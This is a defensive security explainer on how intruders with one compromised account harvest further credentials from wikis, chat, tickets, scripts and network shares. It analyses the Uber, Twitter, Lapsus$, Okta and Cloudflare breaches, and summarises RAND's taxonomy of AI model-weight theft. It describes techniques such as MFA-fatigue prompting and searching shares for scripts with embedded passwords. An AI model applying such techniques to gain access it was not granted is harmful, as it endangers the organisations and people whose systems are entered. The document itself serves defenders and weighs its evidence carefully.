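# How intruders find further credentials in chat, wikis and network shares

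## What a foothold is and why intruders look for more credentials

Organisations keep much of their working knowledge in chat, wikis, tickets and shared folders, including passwords and keys that colleagues wrote down for one another. An intruder who takes over a single ordinary account can often read those notes and use them to log in to other systems. A foothold is the first account or machine an intruder controls, and lateral movement is the step from there to other systems in the same organisation. Intruders can also make that step by exploiting software flaws or extracting passwords from a computer's memory, but both take more skill than reading what colleagues wrote.

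Suppose a company of 900 people hires a data analyst called Marta. On her first morning she gets one login, which she confirms with a prompt on her phone. By lunchtime she can read every public channel in the company's chat, including messages from years before she joined. She can also read most of the wiki, including the engineers' pages on setting up a test server, and other departments' IT support requests in the ticket system, with the replies and screenshots. The shared drive has a folder for each team, and she can open about half of them.

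She is allowed to *do* much less. She can run queries on one sales database, edit her own team's pages and request a holiday, but she cannot restart a server, create an account or look at the payroll tables.

This imbalance is common. A system that pays invoices or deletes backups usually has an owner who thinks about who should be able to use it. Read access to a wiki gets less thought, and somebody sets it once, and broadly, because a wiki is useless if people cannot read it. As the organisation grows, staff change jobs, teams merge, and accounts gain rights that nobody removes. NSA and CISA, two US government agencies whose teams test other organisations' networks, call this privilege creep in their October 2023 list of ten common misconfigurations. They warn that users end up able to "see and/or do" things they should not.

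A written-down password lets anyone who can read it use the system it unlocks, so an account that can only view a page may give an intruder much more than viewing rights. If a wiki page that Marta can open contains the password to the payroll database, whoever controls Marta's account can read the payroll tables. No administrator granted that access, and a review of her permissions would not reveal it.

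### Secrets and the accounts behind them

Here, a secret is a string that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a private key or a token. A token is a string that a service issues, often after a login, for a browser or program to present in place of the password. Incident reports use "credential" for almost any secret, with or without a username attached, but NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, reserves the word for a record that ties an identity to a means of logging in.

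A cloud key is a secret that a program uses to call the services of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS access keys have two parts, an identifier and a secret. Long-term keys never expire, while temporary keys come with an extra security token and stop working after a set time. AWS recommends temporary keys wherever they suffice and advises against long-term keys for human users.

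Many secrets belong to programs. A backup program or reporting script needs its own account, called a service account, to reach the data it works on. Service accounts often have wide powers because their programs have to reach many systems. To keep the most powerful credentials out of scripts and notes, larger organisations buy a privileged access management (PAM) system, which stores those credentials centrally and controls who may use them. Logging in to the PAM system also requires a credential, and a program that fetches passwords from it needs a secret to identify itself, which has to be stored somewhere.

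How much an intruder needs further credentials depends on where the foothold is. NSA and CISA describe a test in which their team tricked an employee with administrative rights into running a malicious file. In under a business day, the team controlled the entire Windows domain, the central system that governs a company's accounts and machines. An intruder with that much access has little need to search old chat messages. Most employees, like Marta, don't have such rights, so an intruder who takes over one of their accounts has to find better credentials. NSA and CISA report that their teams frequently find passwords in plain text, which let them move quickly from a regular user's account to a domain administrator's. This is good evidence that the route works but weaker evidence of how common it is elsewhere, because the agencies do not quantify "frequently" and many of the networks they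 tested ran on Microsoft Windows.

A found password has advantages over breaking in. The system records a valid user logging in, so nobody can tell from the log who was really there. Usually only the account's permissions limit what the intruder can do next. NSA and CISA add that they had rarely met defences good enough to restrict or detect an intruder at this stage. The access can also outlast the foothold. NIST distinguishes short-term secrets, which are useful to an attacker for a limited time, from long-term ones, which let the attacker impersonate the owner until somebody resets them. If the company discovers the intrusion and locks Marta's account, the payroll password on the wiki page still works until somebody rotates it, which means issuing a new credential and making the old one useless. To do that, the company first has to know that the intruder saw the password.

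### Why a second factor rarely protects a program's key

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires more than one kind of proof: something the user knows, has or is. Marta's password and phone prompt are an example. MFA is a strong defence of the login, and Microsoft says it can block more than 99.2% of account-compromise attacks.

MFA protects only the login, which an intruder with a foothold has already passed. Companies commonly connect chat, wiki and tickets to a single sign-on, so one successful login opens all of them.

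The other limit is that programs can't approve a login prompt on a phone. An overnight backup job presents a key, and the service lets it in if the key is valid. Anyone else who presents that key gets the same access.

AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* explains how to use MFA when a program sends requests to Amazon's cloud. The user first sends AWS the identifier of their MFA device and the current one-time code. AWS returns temporary credentials, and requests made with them can carry a marker showing that MFA took place. Requests signed with a long-term access key never carry the marker. MFA usually does not protect such a key, but an administrator can write a policy that refuses any request without the marker, and a stolen long-term key then fails for every action the policy covers.

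The protection depends on somebody writing that policy correctly. AWS describes a case in which people who use the web console get the MFA prompt, while people who use keys from the command line do not. The rule checks the value of the marker, but a request signed with a long-term key has no marker. An administrator who looked only at the console would think that everyone was covered.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has moved further towards compulsory MFA, but it also exempts accounts that belong to programs, which Microsoft calls workload identities. In October 2024 the company began to require a second factor from anyone signing in to Azure's management portal. A second phase, which started in October 2025, extends the rule to command-line tools and programming interfaces when they are used to create, change or delete something, but not when they are only used to read. If a customer runs a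 script under a person's account, that account must now pass MFA, and Microsoft advises moving the script to a workload identity. That is reasonable advice, since some workload identities have no password that anyone could write down, but it moves the script to an account that MFA does not protect.

### How ATT&CK files the behaviour

Most defenders take their common names for what intruders do from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, maintains from observations of real attacks. It sorts behaviour by tactic, which is the intruder's immediate aim, and then by technique, which is the method. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 edition for company networks. Reading employees' notes to find secrets is spread across at least three entries instead of having its own.

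MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), the older of the two entries on credentials, covers those stored in files on local disks and remote file shares. These files include people's notes of their own passwords, lists that a group shares, configuration files, and program code with embedded passwords. The entry also mentions the credential files that cloud tools leave on a user's machine, which an intruder can sometimes copy to another computer and use there.

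MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2023), published three years later, covers credentials in chat messages. It uses "chat" broadly to include email, Slack and Teams, as well as the ticket and task tools Jira and Trello. Copying a stored chat log from a disk falls under the older entry, as taking credentials from a file, while reading the same messages inside the chat service, through a user's machine, the server or an administrator's portal, falls under the newer one.

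Both of these belong to the credential access tactic. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) belongs to a different tactic, collection, which covers gathering the information that the intruder wants. Its repositories include SharePoint, Confluence, Slack and customer databases. Credentials for test and development systems are one of nine items on its list of what an intruder may find there, and others include network diagrams, project schedules and links to network shares. According to the entry, organisations have in some cases secured such repositories badly, typically by unintentionally giving all users overly broad access, and this is particularly common with cloud-hosted services.

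A single action can be both collection and credential access, as when an intruder opens a wiki page to learn how the network fits together and sees a password there. The catalogue also lists similar behaviour in more than one place. LAPSUS$, an extortion group active in the early 2020s, is an example in the chat-messages entry, in MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2020), on Confluence, and in MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2024), on messaging applications. In each, the group did much the same thing, looking through collaboration tools for credentials with higher privileges.

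The ATT&CK catalogue defines techniques well but is a poor guide to how often intruders use them. Its entry on files lists more than forty groups, campaigns and malicious programs, while its entry on chat messages, as revised in October 2024, lists only LAPSUS$. This difference does not show that intruders rarely look in chat. Many of those listed under files are malware that collects passwords saved by browsers and mail programs, which has little to do with notes between colleagues. The chat entry is also newer, and ATT&CK can only include what investigators have published.

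### RAND's list of ways to steal a model

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, produced a second classification, which covers ways to steal the weights of an advanced AI model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They range from unpatched software to bribery to military takeover. For most of them, RAND required evidence that someone had carried out the attack in the real world, though not necessarily against an AI company. It included a few others because experts judged that they were likely to happen or had already happened out of public view.

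One of RAND's nine categories is the compromise of existing credentials, which has four vectors. Two of them, social engineering and password guessing, are mostly ways to get in. The others are "exploitation of exposed credentials" and "expanding illegitimate access". RAND uses the first term for cases where careless authorised users leave credentials where an attacker can get at them, or where a badly designed system exposes them without anyone's carelessness. It uses the second for cases where an attacker who already has some access obtains credentials that lead further.

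A password on an internal wiki page fits both definitions. A careless employee exposed it, but only to people inside, so an intruder had to get inside before using it. Most of RAND's examples, however, fit only one definition. Its examples of exposed credentials include keys in public code repositories, published software packages and phone apps, all of which an outsider can find without a break-in. It also cites a survey in which 49% of employees saved passwords in plain-text documents and 62% shared them by text message or email. Those habits are close to leaving a password on a wiki, but the figures don't measure what intruders did next. RAND's examples of expanding access typically involve technical theft. In the attack on the Sands casino company, intruders broke into a poorly protected test server and used a tool to extract a senior engineer's credentials. In the LastPass breach, they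 recorded an employee's keystrokes.

None of these examples clearly describes an intruder who got in and then read an employee's note. A company that used the two headings as a checklist might scan its public code and protect its laptops against password-stealing tools, but still leave the payroll password on its wiki.

A real breach usually involves several steps, but a list of attack methods has to file it under one. RAND places the 2022 Uber breach under social engineering because it began that way. It places a 2023 leak at Microsoft under faulty configuration because an access token opened more data than its creators intended, including passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal Teams messages. RAND does recognize that attacks involve several steps. When it asked experts how feasible each vector was, it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even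 if many steps remained. By that test, finding a modest credential can matter a good deal. RAND gives the example of an employee login that lets an attacker reset the limits on how many questions a customer may ask a model, and so collect enough answers to train an imitation of it.

In this category, RAND worried most about credentials held by people few would think of as responsible for protecting a model. Experts told RAND that even companies with several layers of access control and encryption may give certain people "break glass" access, which bypasses the normal controls for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. This access can extend to all the relevant encryption keys. The people who hold it may work in IT operations or the legal department, and RAND notes that some of these departments are less technically skilled and easier to attack. The concern comes from expert interviews,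 and RAND gives no count of how many companies have such arrangements.

Microsoft has since closed part of this gap for its own cloud, where emergency accounts must now pass MFA like any other user account. The rule does not cover an encryption key in a file or a password in a sealed envelope. People who need emergency credentials must also be able to find them quickly, even at night with half the systems down, which is a strong reason to write down where they are.

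## Network shares and scripts, and the 2022 Uber breach

Companies had shared folders long before they had wikis or chat, and most still use them. A shared folder, or network share, is a folder on one computer, usually a server, that people at other computers can open as if it were on their own disk. Marta's laptop shows three of them as drives: one for her team, one for forms and policies, and one called "Projects". Other servers have shares that nobody has mentioned to her. Her account may be able to open those too, because the drives on her screen are only shortcuts, and the permissions set on each server determine what she can read.

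### How permissions spread through a shared folder

When someone opens a file over the network on Windows, two sets of permissions apply, one to the share as a whole and one to the folders and files inside it. The user gets only the access that both allow. Administrators often set broad permissions on the share and control access through the folders, so that they have only one set to maintain. If they then grant too much access to a folder, the share's permissions don't restrict it.

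Each folder has an access control list, which names users or groups and specifies what each may do. Few people write one, because a new file inherits the list of the folder where it is created, and that folder usually inherited its list from the one above. An administrator can therefore set permissions for a hundred thousand files once, at the top folder. The people who later save files there rarely look at the list.

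Suppose the IT team at Marta's company set up "Projects" in 2015 and let all staff read it. Four years later, an administrator called Tomás needs a place for some maintenance scripts during a server move, so he makes a subfolder there. The subfolder inherits the all-staff permission, so 900 people can read his scripts, although he never decided to share them. To prevent this, he would have had to notice the inherited permission and remove it. The scripts stay there after the server move ends.

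Groups make the problem harder to spot. The access list on Tomás's folder contains a single entry, "All Staff". Somebody in HR later adds the company's contractors to that group so that they can read the holiday policy, which also lets them read the scripts. A reviewer who checks either the folder or a contractor's account sees a group with a sensible name. To find the problem, somebody has to notice that the group gives contractors access to the folder and also know what is in the files.

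NSA and CISA also include bad access lists on shares in their list of common misconfigurations, and they call shared data a primary target for intruders. In one intrusion they describe, the intruders used a custom program called CovalentStealer to find file shares, sort the files into categories and upload them to a remote server. They also describe ransomware groups that used scanning tools to list the shares they could open. Size and disorder give an old share little protection against software, even if no employee could find anything in it.

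### Why scripts contain passwords

Administrators write many short programs, called scripts, for chores such as copying backups or creating accounts for new employees. On Windows they often use PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. When Tomás runs a script himself, he can type in a password if it needs one. But many scripts run on a schedule at two in the morning, or on every laptop as it starts up, with nobody at the keyboard to enter the password a database requires. The quickest solution is to write the password into the script.

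The quick solution also tends to last because the script runs the same way on any machine and for any colleague who takes it over. Tomás could have the script fetch the password from a vault, but he would have to set that up on each machine, and the script would need another secret to open the vault. The vault would also be one more thing that could fail overnight.

Passwords in scripts tend to give more access than Marta's, since they usually belong to service accounts or administrators. They also tend to be old, because changing one means finding every script that contains it, and missing one can make a backup fail. So administrators often set these passwords never to expire.

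Restricting who can read a script that contains a password helps only up to a point, because a machine has to read a script to run it. A script that every laptop runs at login has to be stored where every laptop can read it. The broad permission is then necessary, and the only mistake is putting the password in the script.

NSA and CISA note that printers and scanners may also store the login for a privileged account so that staff can scan documents straight to a shared drive. Many of these devices still have the manufacturer's default password. An intruder who logs in with it can use the stored account to move through the network.

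### From a contractor's password to Uber's network

In September 2022 an intruder broke into Uber and announced it to the staff in a company-wide Slack channel. In *Security update* (2022), a series of notices published from 15 to 19 September, Uber said it believed the intruder was affiliated with the extortion group Lapsus$. According to The Record's *Uber attributes hack to Lapsus$, working with FBI and DOJ on investigation*, the intruder, who claimed to be 18, sent The New York Times images of email, cloud storage and code repositories, and also contacted several security researchers. Uber's notices cover the beginning and end of the break-in, but most of what is known about the middle comes from the intruder.

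Uber thinks the intruder likely bought a contractor's corporate password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. Vumetric's *Uber Blames LAPSUS$ Hacking Group for Recent Security Breach* (2022) reports that Group-IB, a security company in Singapore, had already noted password-stealing malware on the machines of at least two Uber employees, in Brazil and Indonesia. This gives Uber's explanation some support, but nobody has publicly connected either infection to the contractor.

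The intruder claimed instead to have texted an employee, posed as corporate IT and persuaded the employee to reveal a password, according to KnowBe4's *Uber security breach 'looks bad', caused by social engineering*, which cites The New York Times. Uber is the better source on this point because it had the login records and could question the contractor, while the intruder was building a reputation.

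If Uber is right, a rule allowing logins only from company-managed computers would have stopped the intruder, because the password would not have worked on any other machine. At least one company adopted such a rule after a similar attack, according to *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts that studied major incidents. The rule does not protect against malware on a company-managed computer.

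Uber says that each time the intruder tried to log in with the password, the contractor received an approval request, which at first blocked access, and that the contractor eventually accepted one. The Board calls this technique MFA fatigue. It found that intruders sometimes sent the prompts late at night, and that in a few cases they also wrote to the employee, posing as the help desk, to encourage them to approve.

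A plain approval prompt is weak because someone other than the person logging in can approve it with one tap. Some companies instead use number matching, where the user has to type a number from the login screen into the phone, so a contractor who isn't logging in has no number to type. The Board rates number matching above plain prompts but still considers it vulnerable to phishing, since an intruder who is already chatting with the contractor can supply the number. NSA and CISA describe a similar case from one of their own tests, in which the team knew a user's password but not the code. A team member phoned the user, claimed to be from IT, and got the user to read out the code.

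A FIDO security key would have been the more reliable barrier. The key, or the user's own device, authenticates cryptographically to the genuine website, so the user has no code to read out and no request to approve for somebody at another computer. Of the login controls, this one would have stopped the intruder under either version of the story, because even a completely deceived contractor could not have passed on the second factor by phone.

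Uber's statement goes straight from the contractor's login to "several other employee accounts". The next step in the usual reconstruction comes from people at other companies, who commented within days of the breach. Kevin Reed, the security chief of Acronis, wrote on LinkedIn that the intruder used the password to enter Uber's VPN, which connects remote staff to the internal network, and then found highly privileged credentials on file shares. Jerrod Piker of the security company Deep Instinct described the same sequence in The CyberWire's *Developments in the case of the Uber breach*.

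If they are right, Uber could have stopped the attack at this point by dividing up its network, so that a contractor's VPN connection reached only the few applications the contractor used and not the file servers. NSA and CISA list the lack of such divisions as another of their ten misconfigurations. Dividing the network protects better against contractors' stolen accounts than against employees', because an employee like Marta needs the file servers to do her job.

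### The script and the PAM system

According to Sophos' *Uber, Rockstar fall to social engineering attacks, and you*, Uber said only that the intruders gained higher privileges, but the intruders claimed in a Telegram conversation to have found a PowerShell script containing an administrator's password for Uber's PAM system, the central store for an organisation's most powerful credentials. Sophos' earlier article, *Uber has been hacked, boasts hacker*, describes a screenshot tweeted by the security researcher Bill Demirkapi, with the precise details hidden, that seemed to show how this happened. The intruder had started with an ordinary user's access, looked around the network's unprotected shares, and found an open directory of PowerShell scripts with credentials for administering the PAM system written into them.

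The credential that decided the outcome was reportedly in a script on a network share. The public accounts don't explain what the script was for, how long it had been there, or how the share came to be open. Sophos calls the directory open and the Board calls the share misconfigured, but either description could cover anything from a deliberate setting to an inherited permission like the one on Tomás's folder.

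Uber could have kept the password from this intruder by stopping ordinary accounts from reading the directory. But someone who took over an administrator's account could still have read it, and a colleague could still have copied the script somewhere else. Removing the password from the script would have been better, because then nobody could have read it there, whatever the permissions. It would also have taken more work, since the script would still have needed a way to log in.

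A third possibility was to limit what the credential could access. An unattended job usually needs only one or two passwords from a PAM system. If the account in the script could have fetched only those, the intruders would have gained access to one or two systems. They claimed to have found an administrator's password, which would give broader access. A PAM system keeps working credentials together in one place. Francisco Donoso of Kudelski Security told The CyberWire that it is "pretty much game over" once somebody gets into a company's PAM system.

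Requiring a second factor for administrators of the PAM system might also have stopped the intruder. But a script can't provide a second factor, so a company that lets a script log in as an administrator has probably exempted that account. The company can still restrict the account's password to logins from the server where the script runs. Neither Uber nor the intruders described the protections on this login, but the intruders' story makes sense only if a password was enough to log in.

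### Cloud services, Google Workspace and Slack

According to Uber, the intruder eventually gained elevated permissions to a number of tools, including Slack and G-Suite (now called Google Workspace), which handles a company's email and documents. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) lists the systems that appeared in the intruder's screenshots, including AWS, Google Cloud, the sign-on service OneLogin, the security software SentinelOne, and HackerOne, where outside researchers report flaws to Uber.

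Uber confirmed that the intruder could open its HackerOne dashboard, and said it had already fixed the flaws in any reports the intruder could read. It had not found that the intruder accessed customer data stored with its cloud providers, or the production systems that run its apps. This is consistent with the screenshots, because a picture of a cloud console proves that somebody got in but shows little about what they copied. Uber found that the intruder had apparently downloaded some internal Slack messages and accessed or downloaded information from a tool that its finance team used for invoices. Uber was still investigating when it reported these findings.

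In every account that gives an order of events, the intruder reached Slack after getting the administrator's credential, so the Uber breach is not an example of an intruder finding a password in chat. People often remember it as a Slack breach because the intruder announced it there. The intruder may well have searched the downloaded messages for more secrets, but there is no report that this led anywhere.

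At this stage few preventive controls were left. If the administrator logins for the cloud and Google accounts had required security keys, the stolen passwords alone would not have been enough, unless the PAM system also stored a way to bypass the keys. Otherwise Uber had to rely on detecting the intruder. Uber says its existing monitoring let its teams identify the problem quickly, but this is hard to judge because the intruder posted a message to the whole company. In the intrusions without ransomware that Sophos had studied, intruders typically went unnoticed for 34 days.

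Uber then disabled many internal tools, froze changes to its code, reset or blocked accounts it thought might be compromised, and rotated keys to many internal services. A company would rotate that many keys if it thought an intruder had read its stored credentials, but it would also do so as a normal precaution after any serious break-in, so the rotation adds only a little support to the intruders' story.

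### How good the evidence for the script is

Nearly all of the many accounts that mention the script go back to the intruder, so the claim is less well established than their number suggests. Sophos attributes it to a Telegram conversation in one article and to a tweeted screenshot in the other, but Reed and Piker told the story as fact.

The Board's report lists privileged credentials in a PowerShell script on a misconfigured network share among the badly secured credentials that intruders had exploited. This does not settle the question, because the only source it gives for that item is a CyberArk blog post, *Unpacking the Uber Breach*. CyberArk, which sells PAM systems, published the post on 20 September 2022, five days after Uber's first notice. For other items in the same list, the Board cites its own meetings with organisations that had suffered attacks.

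The Board may still have had better evidence, because it explains that it sometimes cited a public article when an organisation had given it information in confidence. It contacted twelve targeted organisations, of which six gave evidence, four declined and two never answered. It named none of them, so Uber could have been in any of those groups or in none. The Board's report is therefore weak confirmation, not a second investigation that reached the same result.

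The story is still probably true. Uber neither mentioned nor denied a script, a share or a PAM system, and it did not explain how a contractor's login led to elevated permissions on a set of separate tools. An administrator's password for the PAM system would be a simple explanation. Uber also confirmed several of the intruder's other claims, including the access to Slack and HackerOne. However, the intruder's account of getting the first password does not match Uber's. The script is best treated as a plausible claim that many people have repeated but that comes from one interested witness.

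### What "spearphishing alone" leaves out

RAND classifies the breach as social engineering and wrote that the intruder managed it "using spearphishing alone". Spearphishing means deceiving a particular person with a message tailored to them. RAND's source was a Verge article from 16 September 2022, three days before Uber published its explanation that the intruder had used a bought password. If that explanation is right, the first step probably wasn't spearphishing. The repeated prompts were a crude kind of social engineering.

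The word "alone" is a bigger problem, because RAND itself goes on to describe the deception as the first step in a more advanced attack, in which the intruder entered Uber's SentinelOne portal, ran code on other machines and kept long-term access to the network. A contractor's login would not normally open the control panel of a company's security software, so there must have been a step in between, which RAND doesn't discuss.

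Readers draw a different lesson from each version. If deception alone was enough, the remedy is staff training and security keys. Both are good remedies, and keys would probably have kept this intruder out. But they would not have stopped a disgruntled contractor who already had access to the share, or malware on the laptop of an engineer who had just logged in properly, from using the same script.

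RAND's recommendations address this point better than its example does. RAND defines five levels of security for AI companies. From the third level up, where the attackers include criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, it tells companies to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access. A company that assumes this has to check what an ordinary account can read on its file servers, even if its login security is excellent.

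### Whether Uber was unusual

The January 2022 intrusion at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, is often cited alongside Uber, but it is weaker evidence of stored passwords than it appears. Lapsus$ reached Okta's internal tools through the computer of a customer support contractor at Sitel, an outsourcing firm that worked for Okta. In the same list that includes the script, the Board mentions administrative passwords in a spreadsheet and cites a March 2022 TechCrunch article about this intrusion. The article's headline, however, refers to "a spreadsheet of accounts". Sitel publicly denied that the file held any passwords. It said the spreadsheet listed account names from Sykes, a company it had acquired, and only the dates when the passwords were last changed.

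If Sitel was right, the spreadsheet would have helped an intruder choose which accounts to attack but would not have given them passwords. Sitel had good reason to play the matter down, and the journalists were working from leaked documents. Without the file itself, there is no way to tell which account is correct. The case should not count as a confirmed example of an intruder finding passwords in a shared file, even though the Board lists it as one.

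Looking beyond Okta and Uber, the Board describes searching for badly secured credentials as a prevalent way for these groups to gain higher privileges, based partly on what targeted organisations told it. One organisation reported that intruders had found, in a shared knowledge store, its procedures for accessing source code. Lapsus$ and similar groups also searched chat and code repositories. The Board gives no figure for how often such searches took place, but it cites one security company's estimate that 40–60% of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that governs accounts on a Windows network. Reading internal files was one of several methods, and intruders could use more than one in the same attack.

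Government assessments better show how common the conditions at Uber were, because assessors examine networks whether or not anybody has broken in. The NSA and CISA list of ten weaknesses draws on many assessments, including CISA's of more than 1,000 network enclaves, or separate sections of networks. The agencies describe the weaknesses as systemic across many large organisations, including some with mature security. The list includes open shares and poor handling of credentials, which supports the claim that Uber's problems were common, though the agencies did not say how many networks had each weakness.

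CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG) published the most detailed case in July 2025. An American critical infrastructure organisation had invited their analysts to look for signs of an intruder. The analysts found none, but they did find batch scripts, an older kind of Windows script, containing administrators' passwords in plain text.

These scripts were authorised and routine. They created administrator accounts on the organisation's workstations and gave each a password that never expired and was the same on many machines. The script contained the password because it had to set it, so anyone who could read the script on one workstation had the administrator password for many others.

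The analysts then tested this with the organisation's permission. They used the credentials from one script to log in as the administrator on a workstation, and from there opened a remote session on a second workstation. They saw a warning that continuing would disconnect another user, which confirmed that the account worked remotely. This is much firmer evidence than anything public about the script at Uber, because the people who reported the password had found it and tested it themselves.

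This was only one organisation, and the passwords opened workstations but not servers. Access to workstations might still have been useful to an intruder. NSA and CISA explain that when an administrator uses a powerful account on a compromised machine, an intruder there can steal those credentials and use them to move through the whole domain. An intruder with administrator rights on many workstations can wait on all of them for an administrator to do this.

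The finding that nobody had broken in is also uncertain, because the organisation did not send its workstations' event logs to its central monitoring system. The analysts therefore could not check for unusual logins with the shared administrator accounts, which an intruder who had read the scripts would have used to move around the network. CISA and USCG say that, because of poor logging, they could not search for all the techniques they had planned to.

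They ranked the passwords as their most serious finding, and their first recommendation was to store no credentials in plain text. A standard fix for this problem is Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution, which gives every machine its own complex administrator password, changes it automatically, and lets only authorised staff look it up. An intruder who learns one of these passwords gains access to only one workstation, and administrators no longer need a script with a password in it.

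## Chat, tickets, wikis and email

Most passwords in chat, tickets and wikis are there because one person needed to give another access, usually in a hurry, whereas passwords are put in scripts so that a machine can use them.

Suppose a company's payroll database fails at eleven at night. The engineer on call doesn't have the administrator's password needed to fix it. The company keeps passwords in a vault, but the manager who approves requests is asleep, so a colleague who knows the password posts it in the chat channel where a dozen people are trying to help. The database is running again by midnight, but nobody deletes the message or changes the password.

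Other credentials build up gradually through routine documentation. Every new engineer needs the login for the test server, so after explaining it repeatedly, someone adds it to the wiki page for new starters. A departing employee writes handover notes that include the passwords to accounts only he used. Managers rarely discourage this because it is conscientious work.

People often share secrets without noticing while debugging. An engineer may paste two hundred lines of error output into a ticket without seeing that one line contains the token the program used to authenticate. Support staff may ask for a recording of a user's browser traffic, which can include the token that keeps the user logged in. Telling staff not to share passwords does little to prevent this, because few people expect an error log to contain one. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, does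 not ask customers for secrets in support cases, but customers sometimes paste in keys and logs anyway (Cloudflare, 2025).

### What the tools offer an intruder

Most chat, ticket, wiki and email tools keep old text, so a payroll password posted in a channel is still there years later. They also have a search box that covers everything the logged-in account can read, so an intruder can search for credentials instead of listing folders and opening or copying files, as they would have to on a file server.

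Open chat channels have as many readers as a wiki, and for a similar reason. An engineer who asks for help in an open channel gets an answer faster than in a private message, and the next person with the same problem can find that answer. People also attach files, including spreadsheets, settings files and screenshots. An ordinary text search won't find a password in a screenshot, which hinders both the intruder and the company's own security team.

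Companies also connect the tools to one another. For example, a website chatbot opens support cases, and the ticket system posts updates to chat. Each connection, or integration, needs a token, which often gives broad read access without requiring a person to confirm a login. MITRE warns that an intruder who takes over a chat integration can make it search messages for credentials automatically. Intruders also used stolen integration tokens to get into Cloudflare in 2023 and hundreds of companies in 2025.

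### Chat: Twitter and Lapsus$

On 15 July 2020, intruders used dozens of prominent Twitter accounts, including those of Joe Biden and Barack Obama, to ask for bitcoin. The fraud brought in about $118,000. There is little evidence that the breach relied on passwords left in Slack, though many people remember it that way.

The claim comes from a New York Times article of that week, which Deccan Herald also published as *Hackers tell the story of the Twitter attack from the inside*. According to the article, a hacker who called himself Kirk got into Twitter's internal Slack and saw credentials posted there, along with a service that gave him access to the company's servers. The Times heard this from Joseph O'Connor, who had acquired a username through the scheme and said other hackers had told him. The chat logs the Times saw show O'Connor taking no other part in the conversation. People investigating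 the breach told the Times that the claim fitted what they had learned, but they had been working for only a few days.

New York State's Department of Financial Services later investigated, and TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes its report. The hackers phoned employees, posed as the IT help desk and offered to fix VPN problems, which were common because staff had just moved to remote work. They directed the employees to a copy of the VPN login page. As employees filled it in, the hackers entered the same details on the real page. This triggered a genuine MFA prompt, which some employees approved.

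The first Twitter employee whose account the hackers took over had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. The hackers used that login to read Twitter's intranet, including pages that explained how to reach other internal applications. They persuaded four employees in all to give up their login details, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. Denver7's *Twitter hackers got access to accounts by posing as IT desk employees* reports that Twitter said the hackers had targeted employees with access to internal tools, and that the regulator confirmed this.

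Both accounts could be true, since a stolen VPN login could also have led to Slack. The regulator's account explains the takeover without any password found in chat. In that account, the hackers read how the internal systems worked and then obtained logins from people who could use the tools. It deserves more weight because it rests on an investigation, while O'Connor was repeating what he had heard. The claim that the hackers found credentials in Slack is best treated as unconfirmed. The Twitter case is better evidence that internal pages can help an intruder even when they contain no secrets.

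The regulator dates the first calls to 14 July, so the hackers needed about a day. However, savingjournalism's newsletter *Revisiting the Twitter Hack*, whose writer was still checking the facts, puts their first access to Twitter's network at around 3 May. If that is right, they had about ten weeks to read internal material.

The evidence that intruders search chat is much firmer for Lapsus$, because Microsoft tracked the group across many victims and published its findings in March 2022. The group got in with passwords or session tokens that it bought or stole with malware, or by paying employees to hand over a password and approve the multifactor authentication prompt. Once inside, it listed every user and group on the network to learn which accounts had high privileges, and therefore whose credentials were worth finding. It then searched SharePoint, Confluence, Jira, code repositories,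 Teams and Slack for credentials.

Lapsus$ also attacked the wiki and ticket servers themselves. It exploited known, unpatched flaws in Confluence and Jira and took privileged credentials from the machines running them, so a company could lose credentials this way even if its wiki pages contained no passwords.

Microsoft's report does not specify what the intruders found in each system, or how long they stayed in each victim's network. Microsoft was itself a victim. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken some of its source code, and Microsoft found that the group had taken over one account with limited access. Its security team was already investigating when the group announced the theft, which prompted the team to step in while the intruders were still active.

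The Cyber Safety Review Board lists a more specific example, AWS keys stored in Slack, among the badly secured credentials that intruders exploited. The Board cites a Verge article about Okta from 22 March 2022, four weeks before Okta announced that it had finished its own investigation. The example is therefore no better established than the disputed Okta spreadsheet in the same list.

One targeted organisation told the Board that intruders had used internal Slack to pose as employees and deceive their colleagues. An intruder who can't find a password in chat can therefore ask somebody for it, and a request from a colleague's real account is more convincing than an email from outside.

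Intruders also read chat to learn what the defenders know. Microsoft saw Lapsus$ join victims' crisis calls and internal discussions, and MITRE records that Scattered Spider, another criminal group, searches Slack and Teams for conversations about its own intrusion. After a breach, staff have to distribute many new passwords, and the quickest channel may be one the intruder is reading. The Board found that highly effective organisations moved their response to a separate channel.

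### Wiki and tickets: Cloudflare in 2023

Cloudflare's logs allowed an unusually exact count of what an intruder read. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Cloudflare's Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the break-in to an attack on Okta in October 2023, in which an intruder obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed four out of thousands because it wrongly believed those four were unused.

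One of the four credentials was a token that gave an outside service remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which includes the Confluence wiki and the Jira ticket tool. Another belonged to a service account with administrative rights over Jira. The intruder used these two to enter the wiki and the tickets on 15 November, a day after starting to probe Cloudflare's systems. The intruder also tried to log in to Okta and Cloudflare's dashboard, but failed.

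Using the built-in search, the intruder opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of 2,059,357 tickets. The pages covered subjects such as password resets and remote access. The tickets covered secret rotation, ways to bypass MFA, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, which had given the intruder access in the first place.

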